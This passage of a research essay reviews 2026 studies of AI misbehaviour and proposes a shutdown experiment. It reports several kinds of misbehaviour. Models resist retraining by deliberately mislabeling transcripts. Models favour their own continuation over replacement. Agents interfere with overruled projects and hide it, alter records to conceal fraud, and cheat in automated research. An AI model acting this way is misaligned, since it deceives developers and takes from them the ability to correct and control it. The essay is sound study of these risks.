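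The Jerusalem Post reports Anthropic's claim that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have perfect scores on the agentic misalignment evaluation. The score means less for Haiku 4.5 than for some later models, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored a perfect 0% without such training, which is better evidence of a general change.

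### Models that defend their values

A year after the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in newer models from six developers. Several of those they found had little to do with survival. In one simulation, an agent worked for an AI company that planned to remove a model's capacity for a kind of introspection. The agent had already objected on ethical grounds, and its managers had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Only one of the other eleven models hid an intervention, in one run out of 20. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

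Another experiment closely resembles the swaps in the retargetability theorems. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an operator's instruction for ethical reasons. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one condition, the judging model learned that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way. In another, it learned that developers would use the transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose instead. Both conditions used the same transcripts.

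Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls when the correct label would train away the refusals, and in 3.3% when the consequences were swapped. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview were 85.6% and 16.7%. Some of the models' written reasoning included explicit statements that the correct label would teach future models to obey harmful orders.

This looks more like instrumental reasoning than anything in the maths quiz, because the wrong label was useful only for its effect on later training. Protecting one's values from change is one of the classic convergent goals. But developers had taught these models to care about refusing harmful requests. Training meant to make the models safe gave them values that they then protected by interfering with their developers' control over training.

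The judge models could also be steered away from giving wrong labels. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving usable labels and often openly declined. When given an explicit option to decline, several judges still sometimes gave the wrong label, including Opus 4.8, which did so in 16.7% of calls.

Making agents more obedient wouldn't solve everything either. In a simulated fraud, a company founder asked an agent to help with the paperwork for closing his business. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him in 20 of 20 runs, while Opus 4.8 did so in one. In some runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went against the founder's wishes and warned investors. Developers want agents that neither assist a fraud nor try to enforce the law themselves, and making agents generally more obedient or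 more devoted to good causes can fail to achieve this.

Lynch and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, so a low score may only mean that they didn't find the right scenario for that model. The judge experiment used subjects that Claude models care about, and judges from other developers mostly gave the right label. The results are good evidence that these behaviours exist, but weak evidence about which of many possible goals would produce them.

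### Does training on results increase power-seeking?

If the incentive to finish tasks favours B, we might expect more reinforcement learning on tasks to increase power-seeking. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* using OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from many stages of its training. The last stage rewards the model for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding problems. Alparslan and colleagues gave the model the same 76 prompts at each stage, on topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second model judged whether the responses contained reasoning of that kind.

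| Stage of training | Responses with such reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Reinforcement learning, final version | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rate rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Between the first row and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and three started to. The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

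So training on results doesn't have to make this kind of reasoning more common, but the evidence is thin in places. When Alparslan and colleagues used a second judge, the two judges agreed on only 55% of responses at step 200, so the peak is the least reliable number in the table. The test cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models often write much more than that before answering. If the model's reasoning grew longer during training, the cutoff could explain some of the later drop. Maths problems also give a model little reason to gather resources or stay switched on, unlike a job that takes an agent several days.

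Developers can also train directly against power-seeking. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including power-seeking, deception and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for what the user wants). Each training run took about half an hour on one GPU, and the agents could keep trying for up to 48 hours. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

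The main experiments used small models. For power-seeking, the agents worked on a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and had to make it less likely to take covert or harmful actions for a *gratuitous* advantage. This is easier than the cases that most concern Turner, where the resources would help the model do its job, because a model can stop grabbing resources it doesn't need without performing worse. Testing against several benchmarks was also important, because Chen and colleagues found that training against only one didn't generalise.

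Chen and colleagues detected and excluded cheating by the automated researchers in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to conceal steps that broke the rules. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Such errors are less of a problem for Chen and colleagues' results, which could be checked against benchmarks, than for research on kinds of power-seeking that have no benchmark.

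### Swapping roles and swapping rewards

Most of these experiments change a model's instructions or its training data and measure the effect on one behaviour. To test retargetability, we need to swap which outcomes a system favours. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, made a similar swap with roles. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model answered every question twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. They counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was in that role but switching when it was in the role of the replacement.

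Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. When they were the system in use, they tended to invent switching costs that they dismissed when they were the replacement. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. The chat versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, two successive OpenAI models, had rates of 20.3% and 61.3%.

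Such a large difference between neighbouring versions suggests that the details of training matter more here than a general pull towards survival. More reasoning also reduced the bias. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B went from 85.6% to 41.6% when it could reason before answering. If the bias came from working out that survival is useful, more reasoning should have increased it.

The score may also reflect something other than self-preservation. A model assigned the role of the replacement may think its job is to argue for the replacement, as a lawyer would for a client. It would then switch sides when its role changed, even if it had no interest in survival. The experiment also uses models that have already been trained, so it can't show what would have happened if the developers had rewarded something else.

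Turner's training criterion suggests a more direct experiment. Suppose an agent can stop when asked halfway through a job, or carry on and produce either a report or a spreadsheet. We rank these three outcomes by reward in each of the six possible orders, and train 20 copies of the same model on each order. If training follows the rewards, the 40 copies with the highest reward for stopping will stop and the other 80 will carry on. If a habit from earlier training dominates, nearly all 120 will do the same thing. We could then add three more products that require the agent to carry on. The share of copies that carry on should rise from two thirds to five sixths if it depends on the number of outcomes that require carrying on, but hardly change if it depends on a fixed habit.

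That would measure whether rewards can redirect the model, but it wouldn't show much about power-seeking, since it's hardly surprising that agents rewarded for stopping will stop. A second part of the experiment should therefore leave shutdown out of training altogether. We would train different copies to want different products, and only afterwards ask them to stop, sometimes before the product was finished and sometimes after. The possible explanations predict different results:

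| Explanation | Asked to stop before finishing | Asked to stop after finishing | Different starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on is useful for many goals | Most copies resist, whatever their product | Copies comply | Similar results |
| Earlier training taught a habit of self-preservation | Most copies resist | Most copies still resist | Results change |
| Earlier training taught deference to people | Copies comply | Copies comply | Results change |

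More than one explanation could be true at once, so it would be important to repeat the experiment with starting models that had different pretraining and safety training. A habit of always finishing tasks would look much like the first row, but it should also vary between starting models.

No published study appears to have done this with language models. A first round needn't take much computing. If each copy trained for half an hour, as Chen and colleagues allowed per method, the first 120 would take 60 hours on one GPU, though training agents on longer jobs would take more. Another commenter suggested testing whether a model resists shutdown when its goal comes from fine-tuning instead of the prompt. One of the DeepMind researchers expected stronger resistance in that case than in the maths quiz.
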